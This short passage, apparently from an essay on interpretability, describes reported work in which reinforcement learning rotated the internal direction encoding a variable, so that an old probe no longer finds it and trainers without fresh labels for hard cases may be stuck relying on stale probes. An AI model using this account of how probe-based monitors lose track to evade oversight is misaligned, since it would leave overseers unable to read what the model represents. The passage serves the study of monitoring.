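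A network can also keep a variable but represent it differently after training. *Honesty Is a Race* describes work by Nabi (2026) in which reinforcement learning left the information in the network but rotated the direction that represented it. Researchers with new labels can find the variable again by fitting a new probe. Trainers whose goal concerns something they can't check may have no new labels for the cases that matter, so they have to rely on the old probe or on labels from easier cases.
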